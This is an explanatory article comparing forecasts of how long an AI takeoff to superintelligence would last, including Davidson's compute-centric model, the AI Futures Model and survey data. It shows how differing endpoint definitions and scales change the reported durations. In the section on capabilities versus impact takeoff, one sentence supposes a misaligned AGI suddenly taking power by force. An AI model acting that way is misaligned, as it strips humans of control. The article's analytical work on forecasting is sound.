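# Comparing AI Takeoff Forecasts That Define Superintelligence Differently

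## What a takeoff forecast measures

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level, or at least highly useful, to far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described the usual mechanism in 1965, in a passage that Ord (2026) quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design one better than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. AI now does part of the work of building its successors, and several research groups have modelled how fast AI could improve this way. They often express their results as a number of years.

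The forecast length of a takeoff matters for planning. Davidson (2023) argues in his *Takeoff speeds report* that a short takeoff leaves less time to respond to clear signs of danger and makes it more likely that one actor pulls decisively ahead of the rest. But forecasters use different events to mark the end of takeoff, so their forecasts can differ even when they agree about how AI will develop.

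### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, in Davidson's wording, AI that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks a human can. He counts as cognitive anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain. For a plumbing job, an AGI would have to see and hear the leak, choose a plan and decide each movement, but it would not have to hold the wrench.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a different definition. It requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that its developer kept in-house could therefore meet only Davidson's definition, while one that failed at a tenth of each job could meet only this one. *Artificial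 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes AGI as "a family of related concepts", which seems right.

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". He also gave a looser definition, quoted in a lecture by Wilks (2019), that makes the comparison with "the best current human minds" across "many" domains rather than virtually all. According to Wilks, Bostrom concedes that this version is vague. Neither definition quantifies "greatly", so modellers have had to choose a number themselves.

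Bostrom set a higher bar for the end of takeoff than for superintelligence. He measured takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human level to what he called strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days. A machine could greatly exceed any individual person, and so count as superintelligent, long before it surpassed humanity's combined intellect. A five-year takeoff in Bostrom's sense therefore involves a larger gain in capability than a five-year takeoff that ends when a system outclasses the best individuals.

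Some modellers track effective compute, which measures what goes into AI instead of what it can do. It is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the next with 5 × 10²⁶, using new training methods that get the same result from a twentieth of the operations. Effective compute has then grown by a factor of 5 × 20 = 100. Researchers count this growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. The laboratory has gained two OOMs, about 0.7 from added training compute and 1.3 from more efficient software.

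An OOM is not a unit of ability because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, the inputs to a system do not uniquely determine its capability. Ord makes a related criticism of models of AI research that calculate the total supply of AI labour by multiplying the compute available for running AI by the AI's computational efficiency. In these models, higher efficiency increases the amount of work done but not its quality. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since AI could also be working to make itself more intelligent. He says there is still no model of that growth in intelligence.

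### The four parts of a duration

Everyday words for speed have caused confusion in this field. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the use of "slow takeoff" to mean a smooth one. A smooth takeoff could well finish at an earlier date than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to its own development throughout. One commenter adds that "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another, and recommends specifying a start point, an end point and the time between them.

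Suppose a forecast gives a median of three years from AGI to superintelligence, if nobody deliberately slows development. AGI is the start event, superintelligence is the endpoint, the absence of a deliberate slowdown is the assumed condition, and the median is the reported statistic. Changing any of these four parts may change the number, even if the forecaster's views about AI stay the same.

Ord's mathematics shows how the parts fit together. Let A stand for some measure of AI capability, and let f(A) be the speed at which capability improves once it has reached level A. The time needed to climb from a starting level A₀ to a final level A′ is then

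t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A′.

The limits of the integral are the start event and the endpoint, and f includes the conditions. Since nobody knows f, a modeller can try many versions of it and report the median or another summary of the results.

The formula also shows that the effect of a mismatch between endpoints depends on how improvement scales with capability. If improvement is proportional to capability, so that f(A) = kA, growth is exponential and each tenfold increase takes the same time. Moving the endpoint from 10 times the starting level to 100 times then doubles the duration. If f(A) = kA², growth is faster than exponential and the same move adds only 10% to the duration. Forecasters disagree about which pattern AI would follow. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time.

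The statistic a forecast reports is the easiest part to overlook. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts for the year in which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Multiplying the conditional 50% chance by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the same experts' conditional 75% chance by 2065 becomes about 60%. Without the condition, the year by which the chance reaches 50% is therefore between 2050 and 2065.

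### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson distinguishes two meanings of "takeoff." Capabilities takeoff concerns how quickly AI improves as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff concerns how long it takes to get from AI with a significant effect on the world to AI with a transformative one. In economic terms, he puts a significant effect at about $5 trillion a year added to world output. By "transformative" he means a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

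A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but impact can also move slower or faster than capability. Regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy and then ease gradually over decades. Or firms might adopt advanced AI with less delay than they adopted its weaker predecessors, which would bunch the effects together and make impact move faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, rules hold back nearly all economic effects until a misaligned AGI, one whose goals conflict with human interests, suddenly takes power by force.

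He thinks impact is probably the more important question and the harder one to forecast. He also warns that his economic figures leave out various possible delays. Omitting a constant delay doesn't affect the forecast duration, because the delay would push back both ends of the interval equally, but omitting a delay that shrinks over the interval makes the forecast duration too long.

Sarma and colleagues put a deployment stage between capability and social transformation. They observe that AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will exist, while economists typically forecast its economic effects. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

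### Four families of endpoint

Matthew Barnett compiled an early catalogue of takeoff definitions after finding that people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff, when asked what they meant, described something he had not expected. Many of the definitions he collected concern something other than duration, such as whether a single project outpaces the rest of the world or whether progress comes in jumps. Paul Christiano's well-known test depends on the order of events, specifically whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

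Forecasts that do give a duration use four kinds of endpoint. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model includes examples of two. Examples of the other two come from the AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues updated in December 2025, and from a model of software progress that Davidson and Tom Houlden built at the research organisation Forethought.

| Family | The clock stops when | Example |
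|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | AI can do every cognitive task | Full Takeoff Model, automation measure |
| Distance above the best humans | AI exceeds the best humans by a set margin | AI Futures Model |
| Economic or technological growth | Output or technology grows at a set rate | Full Takeoff Model, growth measure |
| Effective compute or years of progress | AI has improved by a set multiple, or by as much as a set number of years would bring at the recent pace | Davidson and Houlden's model |

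The Full Takeoff Model appears in the table twice because Davidson reports both measures. A single run of the model can therefore produce two different takeoff durations. He calls the start and end points of such measures "pretty arbitrary".

Durations from different families are all given in years, but they cannot be compared directly because they measure the time until different events. Suppose one forecaster expects two years until AI can do every cognitive task, and another expects five years until the world economy grows by 20% a year. The three-year difference is not the length of any period that either forecaster predicted, and it does not measure how far they disagree.

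Two durations are *directly comparable* if they have the same endpoint. They are *convertible* if a stated assumption links one endpoint to the other, for example that each order of magnitude of effective compute moves AI a certain distance up the range of human ability. The comparison is then only as reliable as that assumption. If no supported link exists, the durations are *not comparable*, even if their labels sound alike. These categories consider only the endpoint, so comparing two forecasts that share one can still mislead if one forecaster measured from an earlier starting point or assumed a pause.

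### How far wording alone can move a date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey collected 1,714 forecasts of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 774 forecasts of "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

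The pooled forecast gave even odds of the first milestone by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Both dates are now outdated after three years of rapid progress, but the 69-year gap between them is still useful. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that the organisers assigned the different versions at random, so the gap does not come from optimists answering one question and sceptics the other. It also exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date for all tasks moved 13 years closer, about a fifth of the difference made by the change of wording.

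The respondents put a larger gap between the two milestones than the definitions suggest. Jobs consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. The two dates should therefore be close, and a forecast of one should convert into a forecast of the other. But the forecasts may not reflect this link between the definitions if the forecasters never had it in mind.

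Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the question about occupations followed a series about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents might also have pictured physical work only when thinking about occupations, or might have read "automation" as actual adoption despite the instruction. Respondents could have made this last mistake, since Sarma and colleagues make it in their review when they describe the later milestone as requiring economic deployment.

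The form of the answer mattered as well. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away. Those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The published date pools both groups, and it rests on further choices about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) discusses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

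Differing definitions don't explain all disagreement about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that even when definitions are held constant, people with similar training, at the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

These are arrival dates, but Grace and colleagues also asked about takeoff. They asked how likely two outcomes were within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. For a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress, the median answers were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, they were 10% and 60%. Respondents considered the speed-up more likely over both periods, so in their view the world could be changing much faster well before vastly superhuman AI exists.

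## Endpoints defined by the share of tasks AI can do

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) uses the Full Takeoff Model to estimate the time from when AI could take over 20% of the cognitive tasks people do for pay to when it could take over all of them. His median is about three years. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how he counts tasks and what conditions AI must meet before it "could" take them over.

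### What the percentage measures

Davidson weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the formula:

weight of a task = pay that everyone earned while doing that task / pay that everyone earned in total

An editor who earns $40 an hour and spends 500 hours a year proofreading adds $20,000 to the numerator for proofreading. World output is about $100 trillion a year and workers receive about half of it, so a task makes up 1% of total pay if people earn roughly $500 billion a year doing it. AI that could take over 20% of tasks could add something like $10 trillion a year to world output, if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

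Weighting tasks by pay counts an hour of a surgeon's planning for more than an hour of a shop assistant's, and counts unpaid work for nothing. The weights also fix the list of tasks, so Davidson's 100% refers to the work of 2020, although he acknowledges that the economy keeps creating new tasks.

An AI also has to be able to do a task "readily", meaning that firms could profitably adapt their software and working methods to the AI, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. If an AI could handle insurance claims only after a three-year rebuild of the insurer's records, claims handling would not count yet. A task can count even if no firm has made the changes, so AI could reach 100% on this measure while most people still had their jobs.

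Davidson distinguishes *performing* a task from *automating* it. AI can perform a task once some system does it as well as a human professional. It can automate the task only when there is enough computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone doing that work. If people write a billion emails a day, AI has to be able to write more than a billion equally useful ones. The number of workers to replace in other tasks can also grow, because people who no longer write emails may move into programming. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can perform all tasks, but his headline takeoff duration ends when AI can automate all of them.

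He mostly leaves cost out. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour when he wrote it, so he expects AI to be cheaper than people almost as soon as it is good enough. He concedes that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case the date when automation becomes profitable would be more meaningful.

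### From a gap in compute to a number of years

The length of takeoff depends on how much harder it is to build an AI that can do all tasks than one that can do 20% of them. Davidson measures this difference in effective compute and calls it the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). In his best-guess scenario, training an AI with 2020 methods would take 10³² FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP for all of them. The gap is therefore four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

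Davidson admits that the evidence for these numbers is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% to 100%, a gap of about five OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence in humans and other animals suggest about two OOMs, but they don't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. An AI that was very good at some kinds of work and very bad at others could do 20% of all tasks long before it could do the rest. On the other hand, firms often find it hard to hand over only part of a job. If an AI has to be almost able to do the whole job before it is worth using for any of it, the gap between 20% and 100% is small.

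Davidson's slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* contains the simplest version of the calculation. It weights tasks by their share of 2022 output instead of by 2020 pay, but uses the same method of dividing the gap by the speed at which developers cross it.

| Case | Gap | Speed | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.5 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs a year | about 3 years |
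| Aggressive | 1 OOM | 2 OOMs a year | 0.5 years |
| Conservative | 8 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs a year | 16 years |

In the median case, the largest training runs gain 0.3 OOMs a year from higher spending, 0.2 from cheaper computing and 0.8 from better algorithms. Over the previous decade, the total was about one OOM a year. Davidson expects growth in spending to slow as developers reach the limits of their budgets and the world's chip supply, but he expects AI's help with research to double the pace of algorithmic progress.

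The aggressive and conservative results differ by a factor of 32. The gap contributes a factor of eight and the speed a factor of four, so anyone disputing the three-year figure should probably start with the gap.

The Full Takeoff Model replaces the constant speed with a simulation, in which AI takes over more research tasks as it improves and so speeds up its own improvement. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years without this feedback and about five years with it. He then ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff was about three years. It was shorter partly because he redrew the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy, which it plainly could not in 2023. This ruled out many of the wider gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs. The random draws also allowed for AI research being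 easier to automate than other work, which shortened takeoff further.

The most important input is the amount of effective compute AGI requires. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2033. If AGI is only a few orders of magnitude beyond today's largest training run, the compute gap between the start and end of takeoff cannot be wider than that. Developers would also have more room to speed up by devoting a larger share of the world's chips to a single run. After three years of rapid progress, 2033 looks much more realistic than 2043, and by Davidson's reasoning, anyone who prefers the earlier date should also expect a takeoff of less than two years.

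### AI research instead of the whole economy

Davidson also estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% to 100% of a narrower set of tasks, those involved in developing AI software and hardware. The table gives the model's results and his own forecasts, which adjust those results for factors the model leaves out. Each entry is a number of years, and the first column gives the chance that takeoff is shorter than that.

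| Chance | Whole economy: model | AI research: model | Whole economy: Davidson | AI research: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 | 25 |

His own forecasts are more spread out than the model's. He gives some weight to a sudden jump in ability, which would make takeoff very short, and he expects delays in gathering data and putting AI to work that the model doesn't include.

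Takeoff is slower for AI research than for the whole economy at every level in the table. Davidson's chance of a takeoff within a year is a little over 20% for the whole economy and 10% for AI research. The reason is that he expects AI research to be easier to automate than most work, so AI can do 20% of research tasks at an earlier date, when it is contributing less and progress is slower. By the time AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already be able to do 40% of research tasks, and the economy-wide measurement leaves out the slow stretch before that point. AI research therefore has the longer takeoff even though AI can do all of its tasks sooner. A reader who saw only "20% to 100% of tasks, five years" might assume that a longer takeoff means a later finish.

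### Beyond 100%

Davidson compares AI with human professionals on each task, so an AI scores 100% whether it just matches professionals at everything or outperforms every person alive. By the time AI reached 100%, it would probably be well past human level at many tasks, because it would also have mastered the tasks that are hardest for it, but the percentage doesn't show how far past. The three years to full automation therefore don't include any further time needed to reach superintelligence, which Davidson had to estimate separately.

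He defines superintelligence as AI that "very significantly surpasses humans" at nearly all cognitive tasks. His best guess is that it would follow AGI in less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. The slides in *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* call this "more likely than not".

Davidson's main argument concerns software. When he wrote in 2023, AI software was doubling in efficiency about once a year through human effort alone. Developers with AGI could run enough copies to increase the labour in software research more than tenfold, and the copies would need no sleep and might think much faster than people. He infers that the first doubling after AGI would take a month or less. He thinks it more likely than not that later doublings would come even faster, until total AI output had grown by several orders of magnitude. He also expects the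 supply of chips to be growing very quickly by then, because AI would have been helping to design and manufacture them for years.

This could fail in several ways. Each new improvement in software might be much harder to find than the last. Experiments need chips as well as researchers, and researchers who think faster can't shorten a training run that takes months. If AGI needed very little training compute, it might arrive before there were enough chips to run a large workforce of AI researchers. Davidson considers these obstacles and still expects superintelligence within a year, but this guess is much less well supported than his three-year figure. He says the question was not his main focus, and he never specifies how far above humans "very significantly" is.

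The three years end when AI could *automate* everything, while the extra year begins with AGI, when AI can *perform* everything, so the two periods can't simply be added to get "under four years to superintelligence". Either event could come first. A shortage of chips could delay full automation until after AGI. Full automation could also precede AGI in Davidson's strict sense if developers get AGI-like results from a weaker model by running it for longer on each task.

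The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests using the year in which the world could run 10 billion AGIs as an endpoint beyond AGI. In the report's model, this usually comes less than two years after AGI. Davidson thinks AI's collective ability would then significantly exceed humanity's, since the AGIs would outnumber people and spend almost no time resting or in education. This endpoint is closer to Bostrom's comparison with humanity's combined intellect than to the usual definition of superintelligence, because 10 billion systems could meet it without any being cleverer than a good professional. Davidson agrees that it does not require any single AI to surpass humans, although he expects some will have done so by then.

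### "Full automation" in two other models

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) sets out an economic model that links investment in computing to automation and growth. In this model, full automation occurs at a level of effective compute, T, that is enough to train AI to do essentially every task in the economy. Let C be the effective compute behind the best AI, f₀ the share of tasks that AI could automate at the outset, and Δ the gap in OOMs. As C rises from T/10^Δ to T, the automated share is

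f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log₁₀ C − log₁₀(T/10^Δ)] / Δ

Each OOM adds the same number of percentage points until C reaches T, after which the share stays at 1. An AI with effective compute of 1,000T gets the same score as one with exactly T, so this equation explicitly includes the ceiling in Davidson's measure.

The tasks in *GATE* include manual work, which Epoch AI does not separate from cognitive work, so full automation covers physical jobs such as plumbing. That makes it a higher bar than Davidson's in one respect, but it is lower in another because T concerns only what AI is capable of. Epoch AI calculates the number of "digital workers" separately, and AI could reach T before there were enough chips to replace every human worker.

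Epoch AI borrowed the gap from Davidson, but the formula measures it from a different starting point. It runs from the small initial share f₀ to 100%, while Davidson's runs from 20% to 100%. If f₀ is 1% and the gap is four OOMs, going from 20% to 100% takes only about 3.2 OOMs. At Davidson's median speed of 1.3 OOMs a year, that shortens takeoff from 3.1 years to 2.5.

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of the evaluation organisation METR published *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which uses an endpoint just short of full automation. Kwa assumes that the automated share of AI research follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it, so he had to choose a lower milestone. He intends this assumption to be cautious. In the AI Futures Model, on which he based his own, the curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, so AI eventually automates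 all coding.

The remaining 1% matters because humans still have to do it. Kwa assumes that automated tasks take almost no time and that researchers move to whatever is left. Their work then speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of tasks automated. The factor is 2 at 50% automation, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, so going from 99% to 99.9% makes their work ten times faster. This formula holds only if f counts tasks by the working time they take, whereas Davidson counts them by pay.

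With the values Kwa considers plausible, going from 99% to 99.9% of tasks requires another 1.5 to 4.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute. That would take one to four years at the pace he assumes for January 2026, but automation would have made research much faster by the time AI can do 99% of tasks.

Kwa says his model is about when AI automates research, not about takeoff. It has no separate variable for research taste, the judgment of which ideas are worth pursuing. In the AI Futures Model, superhuman research taste is what speeds up progress after AI has taken over the coding. 2032 could therefore be the start of a takeoff forecast, but Kwa's model does not estimate how long the takeoff would last.

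### Comparing the definition with measured data

Davidson warned that the share of tasks AI can do would be hard to measure. AI companies have begun to publish figures that resemble this share. In November 2026 OpenAI released *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), an account of how much its research is sped up by coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming work on their own. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

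The 46% figure is a success rate on the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it does not mean that AI is 46% of the way to automating AI research. If two-to-four-hour tasks made up 30% of a laboratory's work by pay, and researchers delegated half of them, completing 46% of the delegated tasks would cover about 7% of the laboratory's work.

The success rate can also rise when AI has not improved. For example, if agents complete 46 of 100 delegated tasks and researchers learn to stop delegating 20 that always fail, the rate rises from 46% to 58%. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what researchers delegate could affect the comparison.

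The average also combines very different success rates. EconoTimes reports 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some kinds of work are rare in the sample. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that high-level planning accounted for a minimal share of what the agents produced between January and August. For that report, OpenAI had an AI system classify each task as a success or failure, and excluded tasks with unclear outcomes. OpenAI has since updated the method.

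Davidson's definition also gives a reason to adjust in the other direction, because it allows firms a year to reorganise their work around an AI. The agents of October 2026 could therefore probably take over more work than researchers were then giving them. It is also unclear what success rate should count as automation. A laboratory might use an agent that fails half the time if staff can spot the failures in seconds, but refuse to use one that fails a tenth of the time if each failure sets work back a week. Without data on these points, there is no sound basis for converting OpenAI's 46% into a percentage on Davidson's scale.

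A measure from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes closer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes an index of Anthropic's AI research and development that weights tasks by human working time. By this index, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, so leading a task still falls short of replacing the person. The ratings also come partly from Claude.

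Kwa's model, which in effect also counts tasks by working time, uses a very different value for almost the same date. Kwa assumed that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026. He based this range on the speed-up that researchers got from AI, between 1.33 and 2 times. By his formula, a speed-up of 1.33 times corresponds to automating 25% of the work. But an AI can produce that speed-up by helping a little with every task, without leading any of them. AI's share of AI research in early 2026 was either at least 25% or less than 1%, depending on which of these definitions is used.

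## Endpoints defined by distance above the best humans

Measures based on the share of tasks stop at 100%, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) continues its forecast past the point where AI matches human professionals. Its endpoint is an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice the distance between the best human and a typical professional. The forecast therefore depends on how the modellers measure distances in ability, including distances beyond the human range.

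### How the model gets to superintelligence

The model simulates a leading AI company whose AI gradually takes over the company's research. It splits this research into two skills, coding, which covers carrying out experiments, and research taste, which covers choosing experiments, learning from their results and setting the overall direction.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). An AC working without human coders is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI, and it needs at most 5% of the company's computing power. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can also match the research taste of the company's best researcher, using another 1% of the computing power. AI 2027, an earlier forecast by the same group, used the name SAR for a much stronger AI, equal to 30 copies of each of the best researchers, all working 30 times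 as fast. Two durations "from SAR" can therefore have different starting points, even when both come from this group.

In the third stage AI does all the research, and better research taste becomes the main source of speed. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that a company with unlimited coding labour would still have limited chips for experiments, so extra coding would soon stop helping. But an AI with five times the research taste would get five times the value from the same chips.

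Whether this feedback accelerates depends on two numbers. Each time AI software doubles in efficiency, research taste grows by *m* doublings. Ideas also get harder to find, and doubling efficiency again takes β doublings of the total research done so far. If *m* is greater than β, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's contribution to research come faster than the one before. If *m* is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last by a factor of

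2^(β/*m* − 1)

Lifland's median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, which give a factor of about 1.2. At these values, taste alone would therefore not have produced an accelerating takeoff, though it did in 38% of his simulations. Progress can continue without this acceleration because the number of chips in the model also grows over time.

The project revised the model in the summer of 2026. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the earlier version left out the time a company needs to train a new AI model before it can benefit from better software. Including this training time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

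### The three later milestones

The model tracks three milestones beyond the SAR.

| Milestone | Kind of work | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | AI research | Twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above its median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least equal to top human experts |
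| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional |

The modellers use "AGI" loosely, but in their plotted forecasts it means TED-AI. Their test is to imagine placing the AI in the present-day economy with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. A TED-AI could then fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not have enough chips to do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. Read literally, this test is easier than the description in the table, because an AI could replace the people in most remote jobs without matching the best of them.

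The ASI test has the same set-up and the same 95% of remote jobs, but performance must be qualitatively twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The median professional here is the hypothetical median performer if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained professionally for the job.

Both tests leave out physical work, and both allow for failure at 5% of remote jobs. In the simulation, AI continues to improve past ASI towards the limits of intelligence, and the modellers chose a point along the way to call superintelligence.

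### Working out "twice the gap"

The AI Futures Project measures distance in standard deviations (SDs), a unit of how widely people differ. The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the percentile *p* that the AI's ability would have among the relevant group of people.
2. Convert the percentile to a number of SDs above the median, *s* = Φ⁻¹(*p*). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so *s* is where someone at that percentile would fall on a bell curve.
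3. Check whether *s*(AI) − *s*(best human) has reached 2 × [*s*(best human) − *s*(median human)].

The first step fails once an AI is better than everyone in the group, because its percentile is then 100, which the formula converts to infinitely many SDs. The modellers avoid this by imagining an unlimited supply of people from the same source, such as the AI researchers of many parallel Earths. However good the AI is, some tiny fraction of these imaginary researchers would be better.

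Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers. Its best researcher is at about the 99.9th percentile, or 3.1 SDs above the median. A SIAR has to be twice that far above the best researcher, which puts it 3.1 + 6.2 = 9.3 SDs above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in 10²⁰ is that far above the median. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so even if all of them had become AI researchers, it would take about a billion repeats of human history to produce one at this level.

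The model also needs to know how much better that AI's research would be. In the December 2025 version, Lifland assumed that a researcher 3.1 SDs above the median has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Each further 3.1 SDs multiplies taste by 3.7 again, so an AI at 9.3 SDs would have 3.7³, or about 51 times, the median researcher's taste. It would get as much from one experiment as the median researcher gets from 51. (The full model limits how high taste can go, so the gains shrink at very high levels.)

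The endpoint moves when the reference group changes. The table applies the same rule and the same conversion to groups of different sizes.

| The best human is one in | Best human | Endpoint | Research taste at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 SDs | 7.0 SDs | 19 times the median |
| 1,000 | 3.1 SDs | 9.3 SDs | 51 times the median |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 SDs | 14.3 SDs | about 400 times the median |

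A larger group is likely to have a more exceptional best member, and the rule triples that person's distance from the median. An AI could therefore be superintelligent compared with a small laboratory but fall far short compared with a large country. "Twice the gap" is also probably a higher bar for ASI than for SIAR, because millions of people have taken the SAT and no AI company has millions of researchers.

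The choice of median also matters, and it matters more for more selective professions. Suppose that, on a scale of SDs among trained SAT-takers, the typical member of a very selective profession is at 2 and the best member is at 4.5. With the actual median professional, the gap is 2.5 SDs and the endpoint is 4.5 + (2 × 2.5) = 9.5. With the hypothetical median at zero, the gap is 4.5 SDs and the endpoint is 4.5 + (2 × 4.5) = 13.5.

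The modellers standardised the group because otherwise the bar would differ between jobs, depending on how many people do each job and how good they are. But nobody can observe this standard. No one has trained every SAT-taker as a tax lawyer, so the median of that group is a guess, and the ASI test requires such a guess for every job.

### The choice of scale

Saying that one gap is twice another makes sense only on a scale where equal intervals mean equal differences. On a temperature scale, for example, the gap between 10°C and 30°C is twice the gap between 0°C and 10°C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the gaps are 36 and 18 degrees. A ranking of researchers from best to worst does not show whether the gap between the first and second is larger than the gap between the second and third.

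Research taste can be scored in several ways that all put researchers in the same order. Take a median researcher and a best researcher with 3.7 times as much taste. "Twice the gap" gives three different endpoints:

- *In SDs*, the best researcher is at 3.1 and the endpoint is 9.3.
- *In value per experiment*, the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 3.7. The gap is 2.7, so the endpoint is 3.7 + 5.4 = 9.1 times the median. That is only 5.2 SDs on the model's conversion.
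- *In experiments needed to get a given result*, the median researcher might need 37 and the best 10. The gap is 27, so a superintelligent researcher would need 10 − 54 = −44 experiments, which is impossible.

The second scale puts the endpoint 2.1 SDs above the best human, compared with 6.2 on the first. If AI gained SDs at a steady pace, the time between matching the best researcher and reaching the endpoint would be about a third as long on the second scale as on the first, even though the AI and the researchers are the same. On the third scale, AI never reaches the endpoint.

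The modellers use SDs to address this problem, and this works well within the range of human ability. Percentiles depend only on rank, so any scoring method that puts the researchers in the same order gives each of them the same percentile, and therefore the same number of SDs. The modellers therefore don't have to decide whether value per experiment is a fairer score than experiments needed.

They do have to assume a bell curve, though, and this matters a great deal beyond the human range. The logistic distribution has a similar shape to the normal one, with somewhat more people at the extremes, and it keeps every human researcher in the same order. Using it means converting each percentile to the logarithm of its odds instead of to SDs. The best of 1,000 researchers has odds of 999 to 1, and tripling the logarithm cubes those odds to about a billion to one. A SIAR would then be as good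 as the best researcher in a billion (about 6 SDs on the original scale) instead of the best in 10²⁰ (9.3 SDs).

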